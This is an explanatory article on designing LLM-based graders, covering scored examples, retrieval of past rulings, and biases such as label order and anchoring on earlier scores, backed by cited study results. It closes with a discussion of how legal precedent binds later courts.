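Examples help a great deal when the prompt contains no other standard. Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2025), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders*, had GPT-4o grade short student answers from 0 to 100, with neither a rubric nor a reference answer. They then added five marked answers to the same question, chosen at random:

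| Subject of the answers | Typical error, no examples | Typical error, five examples | Correlation with instructors, no examples | Correlation with instructors, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data structures | 20.6 | 14.9 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Computer networks | 26.8 | 21.3 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| School science | 31.8 | 28.0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The gain was much smaller when the grader already had specific criteria. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software for grading with rubrics and tests it on RiceChem, a set of college chemistry answers with 27 yes-or-no criteria. Gemini 3 Flash, checking one criterion at a time, matched 78.0% of the human verdicts without examples and 80.7% with five. Adding the examples corrected 54 of the 819 verdicts and made 32 correct ones wrong. Some of those 86 verdicts would probably also have changed on a rerun with the same prompt.

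In another test, Rao and Callison-Burch removed three examples from a prompt for grading chatbot conversations. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano, but rose by 2.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each version only once, so these differences may be noise.

The models and tasks differ, but the gains are most likely smaller because examples and written criteria partly serve the same purpose. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of models that mark errors in translations, gives more direct evidence. The full instructions worked better than a brief version when the prompt had no examples, but slightly worse when it had well-chosen ones. Good instructions still mattered, because two older prompts did much worse with the same examples.

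Adding a rubric to the scored examples can also make grading more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o a seven-item rubric for mathematical proofs as well as five marked proofs, it graded two of the four questions more accurately and showed no clear change on the other two.

### How many examples and which scores

In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, Kundu and Barbosa (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one low-scoring and one high-scoring essay as examples. The correlation between its scores and one human rater's rose from 0.36 to 0.65 on opinion essays and from 0.28 to 0.50 on stories. Llama 2 got only one example because it stopped responding to long prompts. Its correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.69 on opinion essays and rose from 0.49 to 0.52 on stories. Llama 2 may have benefited less because it is a different model, or because a single essay can't show both ends of a scale. The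 experiment can't separate these two effects.

*Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) supports choosing examples from across the whole scale. It tested Llama models on answers from a series of short interviews, using scored examples from near the bottom, the middle and near the top of the range. On one question, these three examples raised the average weighted kappa from 0.215 to 0.363. Using only high-scoring examples reinforced the models' tendency to score too high, while using only low-scoring ones didn't show them what a top answer looked like.

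Four or five examples worked worse than three in that study, because the scores drifted towards the last example's score. This limit probably comes from the models used rather than the method. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) tested GPT-4o with two, four, six, eight and ten examples, and ten worked best, both overall and on mid-quality answers. More examples also cost more. Running 40 prompts of ten examples each over the test answers, on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, cost about $1,000.

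The range of cases the examples cover may matter more than the number of examples. *Beyond Prompts* chose examples that together included as many types and severities of translation error as possible. Two examples covered about 85% of them, three about 96% and four all of them. Even two examples made the grader much better at finding errors. A builder can do the same with a rubric by checking that the examples show each important criterion both met and unmet.

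Where possible, the examples should come from the same question as the answer being graded. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites earlier advice to do this when grading whether a document is relevant to a search, but that advice rests on tests of one small model. The paper also notes that marking examples for every search would be impractical. The shop can reuse its examples for thousands of refund replies, while an exam board needs new ones for each question.

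With so few examples, one bad choice can badly distort the grader's scores. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) limited this risk by selecting two articles for each score in each field and picking one of the two at random for every prompt. This makes grading less consistent, because the grader sees a slightly different standard each time. Having several experts agree on one fixed set avoids that problem.

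### Clear cases or borderline ones

Clear cases show the ends of the scale but don't help much with the items that are hardest to grade. Suppose the shop's examples are a refund granted on day 5 and one refused on day 90. Neither shows the grader how to handle the customer who asked to return the jacket on day 28 and got an answer on day 33.

Two borderline examples would be more useful. In both, the agent grants a refund on day 34. The first customer initially wrote on day 29, and the accepted verdict is a pass. The second initially wrote on day 31, and the accepted verdict is a fail. Because the replies are almost identical, the grader can infer that the verdict depends on the date of the customer's first message.

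Chu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, built a program called GUIDE that searches for borderline pairs, which are answers similar in meaning but one point apart in score. It starts with a set of marked answers, looks for others that form such pairs with answers in the set, and adds them or swaps them in. It tests promising sets on separate marked answers. The search favours sets that are small, lead to accurate grading and contain many borderline pairs.

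Chu and colleagues report that GUIDE graded physics, chemistry and teacher-training answers more accurately than methods that choose examples by similarity alone, with robust gains on borderline answers. Those methods can miss the boundary between scores because a common misconception may use nearly the same words as a correct explanation.

A set of only borderline cases leaves the ends of the scale undefined. A reasonable starting point is one clearly poor example, one clearly excellent example, and two more, one on each side of the boundary that causes the most disagreement. For the shop, that boundary is the pass mark.

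### Adding reasons

A score alone doesn't show which feature of the work it was based on. The grader might infer from the shop's pair that the first agent passed for being more polite. Adding a short reason to each score, such as "pass, because the customer first wrote within 30 days", prevents this.

GUIDE gives a model the correct score and has it explain why the answer deserves, say, one point rather than zero or two. This saves experts a lot of work, but a model given a wrong score can probably write a fluent justification for that too, so an expert should check both the scores and the reasons.

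In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) put up to 128 examples in the prompt. GPT-4o rated solutions to school maths problems from one to ten, and without examples, nearly half of its ratings changed when it graded the same solutions again. Its ratings became more consistent with more rated solutions that included reasons, but adding solutions without reasons barely helped.

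But those extra solutions had no ratings either, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. GPT-4o also wrote the example ratings and reasons itself, so the study shows that many examples can make a grader apply its own grading habits more consistently, but it doesn't show that they bring the grader closer to human judgment.

### The mix of labels and their order

Tony Zhao and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models tend to repeat the label that is most common among the examples, and the label that comes last. If four of the shop's five examples are passes, the grader may lean towards passing the next reply whatever it contains.

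The usual fix for the first problem is to balance the labels. Autorubric selects examples with a balanced mix of verdicts, so that the grader doesn't infer from the mix how often work should pass. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* also used equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

The effect of order is harder to remove, because some example has to come last. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026), models guessed each example's grade before seeing the correct grade. When the examples changed with each candidate's essay, the models' grades leaned towards those of the latest examples. A fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay worked better.

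A fixed order applies the same distortion to every item, which helps consistency but not accuracy. *Order Matters* (2025) distinguishes two effects that a builder can measure. Order sensitivity is the change in accuracy when the same examples appear in a different order, and selection sensitivity is the change when different examples appear in a fixed order. If reordering the shop's five examples changes many verdicts, finding better examples won't solve the problem, and the builder should try fewer examples or another model.

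### Keeping the examples out of the test

A builder should never test a grader on items that are among its examples, because the grader can copy their scores. Rao and Callison-Burch set aside 20 of their 100 chatbot conversations to supply examples and tested the grader on the other 80.

If the builder tries many sets of examples and keeps the one with the highest accuracy, some of that accuracy will be luck. The shop would need three groups of marked replies: one to supply examples, one to compare sets of examples, and one to test the chosen set once at the end. *Beyond Prompts* reduced the risk of picking a lucky set by choosing examples to cover error types rather than for the scores they produced.

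### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

Builders sometimes save money by having a model grade many items in one conversation. Each verdict then stays in the prompt and can act as an example for later items, one that nobody chose or checked.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested this with 12 models and three yes-or-no questions: whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. The models judged each item in a fresh conversation and again after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, which were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. Temkit repeated each condition ten times and compared the most common verdicts.

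The earlier verdicts changed the outcome in 15.3% of cases overall, 29.3% for code and 6.4% for meals. Items on which a model already gave inconsistent verdicts shifted about twice as much as those on which it always gave the same verdict. Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty. In a smaller test on two models, five mostly negative verdicts had the same effect whether they were placed at the start, at the end or throughout the conversation.

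The direction of the effect is less clear. Temkit describes an overall shift towards "no", but by the paper's formula, the negative score after mostly "no" verdicts means "no" became less likely. In a follow-up on two small models, both kinds of history also made "yes" more likely. The share of changed verdicts doesn't depend on which reading is right.

The safest fix is to grade each item in a new conversation, with the same scored examples each time. Where that costs too much, Temkit suggests mixing items that will probably pass with items that will probably fail. The evidence for mixing is weak. In a batch sorted from good items to bad ones, the share of "no" verdicts rose steadily, but a perfect grader would have produced the same pattern.

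### Good work that resembles none of the examples

A fixed set of examples covers only the situations its author thought of. Suppose that in every example in the prompt, the agent either grants or refuses a refund. A customer then asks for a refund because a coat is too small. The agent notices that the shop sent the wrong size and arranges a free replacement, which the customer prefers. The grader might match this reply to the refusals and fail it.

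A rubric criterion such as "solves the customer's problem" applies even to replies the rubric's author didn't anticipate, though rubrics can also miss unexpected solutions. An example has no stated scope, so the grader has to infer which of its features matter. A high-scoring essay with five paragraphs may lead the grader to require five paragraphs in every essay. Giving the reasons for each score makes the relevant features clearer, and including two excellent examples that take very different approaches shows that there is more than one way to earn full marks.

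Average accuracy on a test set is unlikely to reveal this problem, because unusual good work is rare. A builder should add some to the test set and check its scores separately. Ordinary code can also measure how similar each new item is to the nearest example, as GUIDE does when it looks for borderline pairs, and send the least similar items to a person.

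## Retrieving past rulings on similar work

A store of past rulings can provide different examples for each new item, instead of one fixed set for every item. A search program finds the past rulings on the most similar work. Then either the grader reads them before deciding, or a fixed procedure turns their labels into a verdict.

### From a new item to a verdict

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps: find similar cases, decide which of them apply, and derive the decision from those that do.

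The first step usually uses text embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program computes a list for every stored ruling once, then computes one for each new item and picks the rulings whose lists are nearest. Chen and Zhang used a general-purpose embedding model from OpenAI and retrieved the 15 nearest cases.

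Keyword search is an older alternative. A standard formula, BM25, ranks stored cases by the words they share with the new item, giving rare words more weight. It needs no embedding model, but it can miss a ruling that describes the same situation in different words. *Beyond Scores* (Fateen, Wang and Mine, 2024) uses a third method, ColBERT, which matches each piece of a student's answer with the most similar piece of a stored answer and adds up the similarities.

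All three methods measure how similar two texts are, which doesn't determine whether they should get the same verdict. A record where the customer first wrote on day 28 looks almost identical to one where they first wrote on day 32, but the shop should treat the two differently.

The second step deals with this problem by having the grader compare each retrieved case with the new item and either accept it as a precedent or set it aside, which is a simple form of distinguishing. Chen and Zhang asked GPT-4 Turbo about one retrieved case at a time, so each decision took 15 calls. Their prompt included the earlier decision as well as the earlier comment, so the model could have favoured cases whose outcome matched the decision it would have made anyway. The precedents would then affect its decisions less than they appear to.

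In the third step, ordinary code takes the most common label among the accepted cases. If there is a tie, the code uses the nearest case's label. If the grader has set every case aside, the code still uses the label of the nearest retrieved case, but sending the item to a person would be safer because the store probably contains nothing suitable.

This vote makes the accepted rulings binding, because their labels determine the verdict. A builder can instead treat the rulings as persuasive by putting them in the prompt and letting the grader reach its own verdict.

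### How one wrong label reverses a verdict

Suppose the search for the jacket reply returns three past replies, and someone recorded the wrong label for the scarf:

| Past reply | Customer first wrote | Shop granted the refund | Correct label | Stored label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots | Day 29 | Day 31 | Pass | Pass |
| Scarf | Day 27 | Day 34 | Pass | Fail |
| Coat | Day 32 | Day 32 | Fail | Fail |

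If the grader accepts all three as precedents, the stored labels give one vote for a pass and two for a fail, so the agent fails for a correct decision. With the correct labels, the vote would be two to one for a pass. A more careful grader would exclude the coat case, because that customer wrote after the deadline. The vote would then be tied, and the verdict would depend on whether the boots case or the scarf case was nearer.

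Labeling errors are most likely to reverse a binding vote when the past rulings disagree. Suppose each stored label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. If all three labels should be passes, at least two must be wrong to produce a fail, which happens 2.8% of the time. If the labels should split two to one, errors reverse the verdict 17.2% of the time. Splits are most likely on borderline items, where the shop most needs its past rulings.

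Retrieving more cases gives some protection. With 15 cases split ten to five, reversing the result takes three wrong labels on the majority side. But the extra cases are less similar to the new item. The error can also multiply. If the shop stores the jacket's wrong verdict as a new ruling, the next search may find two wrong labels instead of one.

### Rules against cases in five groups

Chen and Zhang compared decisions based on written rules with decisions based on past cases. In one task, people and GPT-4 Turbo decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities: r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole (where members ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict).

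In the other task, they rated the toxicity of social media posts from one to five. The aim was to match the ratings of a particular group, either people who had seen toxic content but never been its target, or people who had also been its target.

In the rules condition, the decision-makers had the community's published guidelines or a list of guidelines for rating toxicity. In the cases condition, they picked precedents from 15 retrieved cases, and the vote gave the decision. The 95 human participants came from the Reddit communities themselves or, for the toxicity task, from a survey platform. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the cases were than the rules:

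| Group | Gain for people | Gain for GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, seen but not targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, seen and targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 | 10.6 |

The gains were statistically significant for both people and the model in the first four groups, but not in r/AmItheAsshole (p = 0.72 for people and 0.23 for the model). Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators lean towards keeping even doubtful comments, which would leave less ambiguity for past cases to resolve.

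The size of the gains is uncertain because the samples were small. Participants judged comments in batches of ten, and the human results cover only one batch for r/Coronavirus and two for r/Games.

This study measured accuracy as agreement with the group's own decisions. For the Reddit comments, the correct answer was whatever the moderators had done. For toxicity, it was the group's average rating, rounded to a whole number. The past cases came from the same moderators and raters, so they contained information about those people's habits that the written rules lacked. The two toxicity groups had the same guidelines, so the guidelines couldn't express any difference between them.

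This is a reasonable standard for a community that sets its own norms. It would be a poor one for the shop if its agents had often refused refunds after the shop was slow to answer, because a grader that learned from those refusals would score well for repeating them. Chen and Zhang also didn't test rules and cases together, although they expect them to complement each other.

### How many cases to retrieve and whether they bind

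Chen and Zhang also calculated what the vote would have been with only the nearest 1, 3, 5 or 10 cases. Their detailed results show no consistent relationship between the number of cases and accuracy, and no significant difference between one setting and the next, although they describe larger numbers as beneficial in their abstract.

In most groups, accuracy levelled off as more cases were retrieved. It levelled off at three to five cases for r/Coronavirus and one of the toxicity groups, but was still improving at ten for r/Games. Results with one or three cases were erratic. With so few, sometimes none of the retrieved cases has the right outcome, so there is no correct one to choose. A builder can find the right number of cases only by testing on items with known verdicts.

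Chen and Zhang also tested whether precedents need to be binding, but only with people. After picking precedents, each participant made a final decision that didn't have to follow them. In the four groups where the binding vote had been more accurate than decisions based on the rules, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than the rule-based ones. In r/AmItheAsshole, the free decisions were 20 points more accurate than the rule-based ones, while the binding vote was not more accurate.

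In those four groups, people seem to have picked useful precedents but departed from them in ways that made their decisions less accurate. This evidence is indirect, because Chen and Zhang compared each method with the rules and didn't report testing the methods against each other. They left out the free version for GPT-4 Turbo because the precedents wouldn't all fit into one prompt. Current models can read much longer prompts, which makes showing rulings to the grader the easier option, so this gap in the evidence matters more now.

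### The labels and the facts pull in opposite directions

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested how past rulings in the prompt affect a model's decision. Their models decided customers' requests themselves instead of grading an agent's reply, but the task is close to the shop's. Each prompt contained a written policy, a request, three past cases and an instruction to decide by applying the policy.

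A researcher on Yao and colleagues' team paraphrased nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules, Apple's warranty and eBay's guarantee, and wrote 310 requests that looked borderline. The team kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved one to three times in four tries when shown no past cases. Each of these had six near-copies with a few details changed. Three were "approvable", meaning that the changed facts supported approval under the policy, and three were "deniable". The model saw one set of three at a time, all labelled "approve", all labelled "deny", or unlabelled.

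In one request, a customer had bought a game on Steam nine days earlier and played it for three hours when an update removed the advertised co-op mode. The policy guarantees a refund within 14 days if the game has been played for under two hours, and leaves other requests to discretion. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved this request once in six tries. When shown three deniable cases, it never approved the request if they were labelled "deny" and always approved it if they were labelled "approve".

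Across all 65 requests, with six decisions on each, DeepSeek's approval rates were:

| Facts of the past cases | Labelled "approve" | No labels | Labelled "deny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvable | 44.1% | 33.1% | 5.6% |
| Deniable | 73.6% | 59.2% | 28.7% |

Comparing the first and last columns of figures shows the effect of the labels. Changing "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 38.5 points with approvable facts and 44.9 points with deniable ones, an average of 41.7 (95% interval 31.3 to 52.0). The effect was 32.7 points for a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna. On a separate set of invented policies, it was 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

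The middle column shows the effect of the cases' facts alone, without labels. DeepSeek approved the request 26.2 points less often when shown approvable cases than when shown deniable ones, and Luna approved it 21.0 points less often. A builder would probably expect the opposite, since an approvable case that closely resembles the request looks like a reason to approve it.

Correct rulings can therefore shift decisions in an unexpected direction. DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the requests without past cases. Three cases correctly labeled "approve" lowered this to 44.1%, and three correctly labeled "deny" lowered it to 28.7%. Retrieval could make a shop's decisions stricter even if its records were perfectly accurate.

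These effects don't seem to depend on how the past cases reach the model. In another test with DeepSeek, the label effect was between 40.8 and 46.3 points whether the cases arrived in a user's message, in the model's own earlier message or as the result of a database search. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points on the invented policies. Without past cases, reasoning also lowered its approval rate from 54.4% to 25.0%, which may partly explain the smaller effect.

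### Two readings of the facts effect

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of the facts. In the first, discriminative inference, the model notices what the request lacks. For example, three customers met the policy's limit by playing for less than two hours, and the contrast makes it clear that a customer who played for three hours didn't. This resembles how a lawyer distinguishes a precedent. It can be sensible, but the model may also wrongly treat a difference as decisive when the policy leaves the matter to discretion.

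The second explanation is a contrast bias. Strong cases raise the standard of comparison, so an ordinary request looks weaker beside them regardless of what it lacks, much as an average essay can look worse after three excellent ones.

To test whether the effect simply corrected mistakes, three people judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone. They agreed on approving 19 and denying 20, and found too little information to decide the last one. The approvable cases lowered approval by 24.6 points on the requests people approved and by 23.3 points on those they denied. If the cases had only revealed real weaknesses, they should have lowered approval mainly on the requests people denied. The interval for the difference between the two effects runs from −25.2 to 23.5 points, so a sizeable difference remains possible. But the effect was clearly present on the requests people approved, where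 it moved DeepSeek away from their answer.

Both explanations are consistent with this result, since a model can wrongly treat a missing feature as decisive. To tell them apart, researchers would need approvable cases that rely on rules unrelated to anything the request lacks. If the model is using discriminative inference, these cases should have no effect. If it has a contrast bias, they should still lower approval. Only four of the 65 requests came with such cases, too few to settle the question.

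The answer would affect how a builder should present rulings. If the model is inferring which differences matter, recording the deciding reason with each ruling might help. If strong cases raise the model's standard for approval, a balanced mix of approvals and denials would probably help more. Yao and colleagues tested neither remedy.

### Less similar cases and clearer requests

A real store won't always contain a near-copy of the new item. To imitate a looser match, Yao and colleagues gave each request the near-copies written for another request under the same policy. They ran both versions together on DeepSeek:

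| Past cases shown | Effect of the labels | Effect of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of this request | +42.7 | −29.0 |
| Near-copies of another request | +9.0 | −22.3 |

With the looser matches, the labels kept only about a fifth of their influence, and the interval for the remaining effect reaches down to zero, while the facts kept about three-quarters of theirs. The two sets of cases also differed in which rules they involved, so lower similarity may not fully explain these drops. Still, loosely related rulings can influence the grader through their facts even when it mostly ignores their labels, so a builder can't assume they are harmless.

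The requests in these experiments were close calls for DeepSeek. In another test, Yao and colleagues added 72 cases, most of them clear, and gave every case the near-copies of another request. Changing the labels moved the added cases by 4.0 points and the borderline ones by 11.5. The 4.0-point effect narrowly missed the planned significance threshold (p = 0.0504). The labels had no detectable effect on cases that DeepSeek always denied without past cases (an estimated −0.3 points).

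This doesn't prove that clear cases are safe, because these precedents have little effect even on borderline requests. Without past cases, Luna gave the same decision in all six tries on 45 of the 65 requests, yet changing the labels on near-copies still moved its approval rate on those 45 by 27.2 points. Testing a grader for random noise therefore won't identify every item whose decision a wrong label could change.

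Yao and colleagues also tested 24 requests with an answer that code could compute, such as whether a return fell within 14 days. DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time on its own, 93.8% with three correctly labelled cases and 81.2% when those labels were reversed. The difference between correct and reversed labels could be due to chance, because its interval runs from −1.5 to 31.9 points. Correct rulings may therefore help a model apply a clear rule, and wrong ones may do less harm there than on close calls. The shop could avoid the risk by having ordinary code count the days.

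A builder should check the most frequently retrieved rulings first, because wrong labels matter most when a stored case closely matches the new one. Yao and colleagues also tried having a model decide each retrieved case again before showing it.

### Retrieving graded student answers

Past rulings are well suited to grading in schools, because hundreds of students answer the same question and teachers have already marked many of the answers. Fateen and colleagues tested the approach on short answers about computer networks, which graders had labelled correct, partially correct or incorrect. Their program retrieved the graded answers most similar to each new answer and showed them to a model along with the new answer and a reference answer.

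They also tried a vote that involved no grader, giving each new answer the most common label among the nearest stored ones. The table shows how often each method matched the human label:

| Method | New answers to stored questions | Answers to new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 54.0% | 47.1% |
| Vote of the five nearest answers | 73.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, no retrieved answers | 69.1% | 71.6% |
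| Llama 3 70B, five retrieved answers | 76.6% | 71.4% |

On questions already in the store, the simple vote beat Llama without retrieved answers and came within three points of Llama with them, so most of the information needed for the verdict was in the neighbouring labels. Chen and Zhang chart a similar vote, which counts every retrieved case whether or not it applies, but they don't report its accuracy in numbers. This vote is worth running as a baseline for any builder with a store of rulings. If the grader barely improves on it, most of the grader's apparent skill comes from the store.

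On stored questions, five retrieved answers raised the score of the smaller model, Llama 3 8B, from 44.8% to 74.2% but lowered Mixtral 8x22B's from 72.6% to 70.2%. These models are old, and a current one would probably need less help.

On new questions, the search could return only answers to other questions. The vote then lost 13 points, and Llama 3 70B gained nothing from retrieval. A store of refund rulings would probably be just as unhelpful for an unusual reply, such as one that offers a free replacement to solve the customer's problem. The search would still return the nearest refunds and refusals, and a binding vote would apply their rulings to the reply. As with scored examples, items with no close match should go to a person.

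Fateen and colleagues also asked five teachers to rate the models' feedback. On stored questions, the average accuracy rating, on a scale from −2 to 2, fell from 0.91 with no retrieved answers to 0.46 with five. The teachers disagreed widely, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but better labels didn't guarantee better explanations. Models often copied the style of the retrieved feedback, and the teachers found some of it too brief.

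*Enhancing LLM-Based Short Answer Grading with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chu, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes GradeRAG, a system that stores experts' reasons as well as their scores. It retrieves similar graded answers and passages from curriculum documents. The researchers tested it with GPT-4o mini on three science questions, each scored separately for core ideas, scientific practices and broader concepts.

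With no graded answers in the prompt, the curriculum passages improved accuracy on all nine combinations of question and score type. With six graded answers, the passages helped on only five, so the passages and graded answers probably supplied some of the same information.

The graded answers had mixed effects. Adding three graded answers to prompts without curriculum passages raised accuracy for core ideas from 21.7% to 60.9% on the first question and from 35.5% to 74.2% on the second. But accuracy for broader concepts on the third question fell from 56.5% to 30.4%. The study had only 31 to 47 student answers per question and didn't compare retrieved answers with the same number chosen another way, so it can't show how much the search contributed.

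GradeRAG's highest accuracy, 95.7%, is also misleading. It was for broader concepts on the first question, where nearly every student had the same score and kappa was zero.

Past rulings can also help a builder learn about the graders. In Ito and Ma (2025), *Ensemble ToT of LLMs and Its Application to Automatic Grading System*, three models first grade old student answers so that the system can identify each model's tendencies. The three models then grade the new answer separately, and a model combines their verdicts by writing a debate between them that accounts for those tendencies.

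### An earlier score for the same item

A search for similar work can also find an earlier version of the same work. Suppose an agent's reply fails because it doesn't explain how to return the jacket, and the agent adds the explanation. When the shop grades the new draft, the closest match among its past rulings will probably be the ruling on the failed first draft.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how seeing an earlier score affects a grader. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, in about 192,000 calls. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers of moderate to good quality. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it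 carried no information about the text.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For the first seven models, the 95% interval for the change in score was entirely below zero, although the drops for Gemma and Llama 3.3 were tiny. Scores dropped least for code reviews, by an average of 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text.

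The previous score may not be the only cause, because the prompt also included an attempt number. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned only a revision, and 4.36 when it also included the attempt number and previous score. The average was almost the same whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9, so on this text a sign of an earlier failure seems to have mattered more than its severity.

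In a test on a single summary, Kapetanovic and colleagues then told GPT-4.1 to disregard previous scores, attempt numbers and revision history. The history lowered the summary's score by 0.43 points without that instruction and by 0.46 points with it. Asking the model to analyse each criterion before scoring increased the drop to 0.63 points.

The warning worked better on a different task, classifying business messages by whether they complied with a company's rules. On messages that an older system had classified correctly, a wrong earlier label in the prompt lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. On messages that the older system had misclassified, showing GPT-4.1 the old label cut the share it corrected from 21.6% to 11.3%.

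Since a warning is unreliable, the shop's search should skip every earlier draft of the reply being graded. To find out whether the agent fixed the original fault, the shop can use a separate call and keep the answer out of the grading prompt.

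## What following precedent gains and costs in courts

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a court's ruling on a disputed point becomes part of the law, so later courts must either follow it or show that their case is different. A past ruling retrieved for a model grader, by contrast, influences the grader only because it is in the prompt.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates this from a weaker use of past decisions, in which an earlier decision is treated only as good evidence of the right answer and a later court can ignore it if it finds a mistake. In France, the official view is that courts only apply the law the legislature makes. Even there, the law of civil wrongs grew out of five short articles of the civil code, and lawyers regularly cite the many cases that interpret them.

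### Which courts bind which

Under vertical precedent, a court must follow the courts above it but doesn't have to follow those below it. A US federal trial judge follows the court of appeals for the same region, and the English Court of Appeal follows the country's highest court.

Horizontal precedent is a court's duty to follow its own earlier decisions, and its strength varies. Until 1966, England's highest court could not overrule itself, so only Parliament could undo its mistakes. Now even a precedent that plainly applies creates only a presumption that the court will follow it. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, points out that this presumption means nothing unless a court needs a better reason to overrule a decision than it would have needed to decide differently in the first place.

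Horizontal precedent can be weak, as it is in the US Supreme Court. When the Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in *Dobbs* (2022), the majority called following precedent a "norm but not an inexorable command", as Caputo notes, while the dissenting justices accused the majority of abandoning *stare decisis*. Schauer had already concluded from earlier studies that precedent rarely explained the Court's decisions. Justice Potter Stewart was one exception. He dissented when the Court struck down a ban on contraception, but later accepted that decision as precedent and relied on it in *Roe*.

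### What part of a ruling binds

Most cases set no precedent, because the two sides agree about the law and dispute only what happened. When the sides dispute the law, the judgment normally has five parts: the facts, the legal question, the court's reasoning, its ruling on the question, and the result.

Lawyers call the binding part of a ruling the holding, or *ratio decidendi*, and the court's other remarks *obiter dicta*. Suppose the shop's manager rules that the jacket refund stands because the customer wrote in time, and adds that damaged goods should have no deadline. The remark about damaged goods is dicta, since the jacket wasn't damaged. Courts differ on what counts as a holding. According to *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (Tyler, 2020), most count a statement only if it was necessary for the outcome. Several state courts and one federal court of appeals count any ruling that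 expressly resolves an issue in the case.

The scope of a ruling can also be unclear. In one well-known case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The ruling could apply to drinks, to anything people consume, or to any product that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Lawyers usually settle such questions by reading the court's reasoning.

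Arthur Goodhart, an early twentieth-century legal scholar, proposed that a precedent consists only of the material facts and the result. Most retrieval systems store much the same thing. Critics usually object that without the court's reasoning, nobody can tell which facts were material or how to describe them. In the ruling on the boots, for example, the reply could have passed because the customer wrote within 30 days or because the shop was only one day over the limit. Only the first reason covers the jacket, which the shop dealt with on day 33.

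### Two accounts of how a ruling constrains

Legal theorists disagree about what in a precedent binds later courts. Larry Alexander (1989) holds that a precedent lays down a rule, much as a statute does. Grant Lamond (2005) holds that it records how a court weighed the reasons in one case, and that later courts must treat that weighing as correct.

The encyclopedia's main example is about a trustee, who manages property for someone else, the beneficiary. The trustee has the legal power to transfer the property, but wrongly gives some of it to a recipient who acts in good faith. A court orders the recipient to return it because she received trust property, in breach of trust, without paying for it. A second case has the same facts, except that the recipient has since relied on the gift by using it as security for a loan.

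If the first court laid down a rule, the second recipient has to return the property too. She meets all three conditions, and the rule has no exception for loans. A court could reach another result only if it had the power to change the rule.

On Lamond's account, the first court decided that the three facts outweighed the recipient's good faith and the trustee's power to transfer. That court never considered a loan, so the second court is free to decide that the loan justifies a different result. But the second court cannot let the recipient keep the property merely because she acted in good faith, since the first recipient did too and such a ruling would imply that the first decision was wrong.

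John Horty's *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) makes this idea precise by treating each decision as a ranking of reasons. The first trust case gives:

{trust property, breach of trust, no payment} > {good faith, power to transfer}

A later court may reach any decision that fits all the existing rankings. If a third recipient knew about the breach, she has fewer reasons on her side than the first one did, so she must return the property. The loan adds a reason that no court has ranked, so the second court may decide either way. Its decision adds a ranking that later courts must respect.

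The rule account makes outcomes easier to predict, but it has trouble explaining why any court can distinguish a precedent. The English Court of Appeal can't overrule the highest court, yet it may narrow that court's ruling by pointing to a new fact in the later case. If precedents were rules, this would let a lower court rewrite a higher court's rules, which would be strange.

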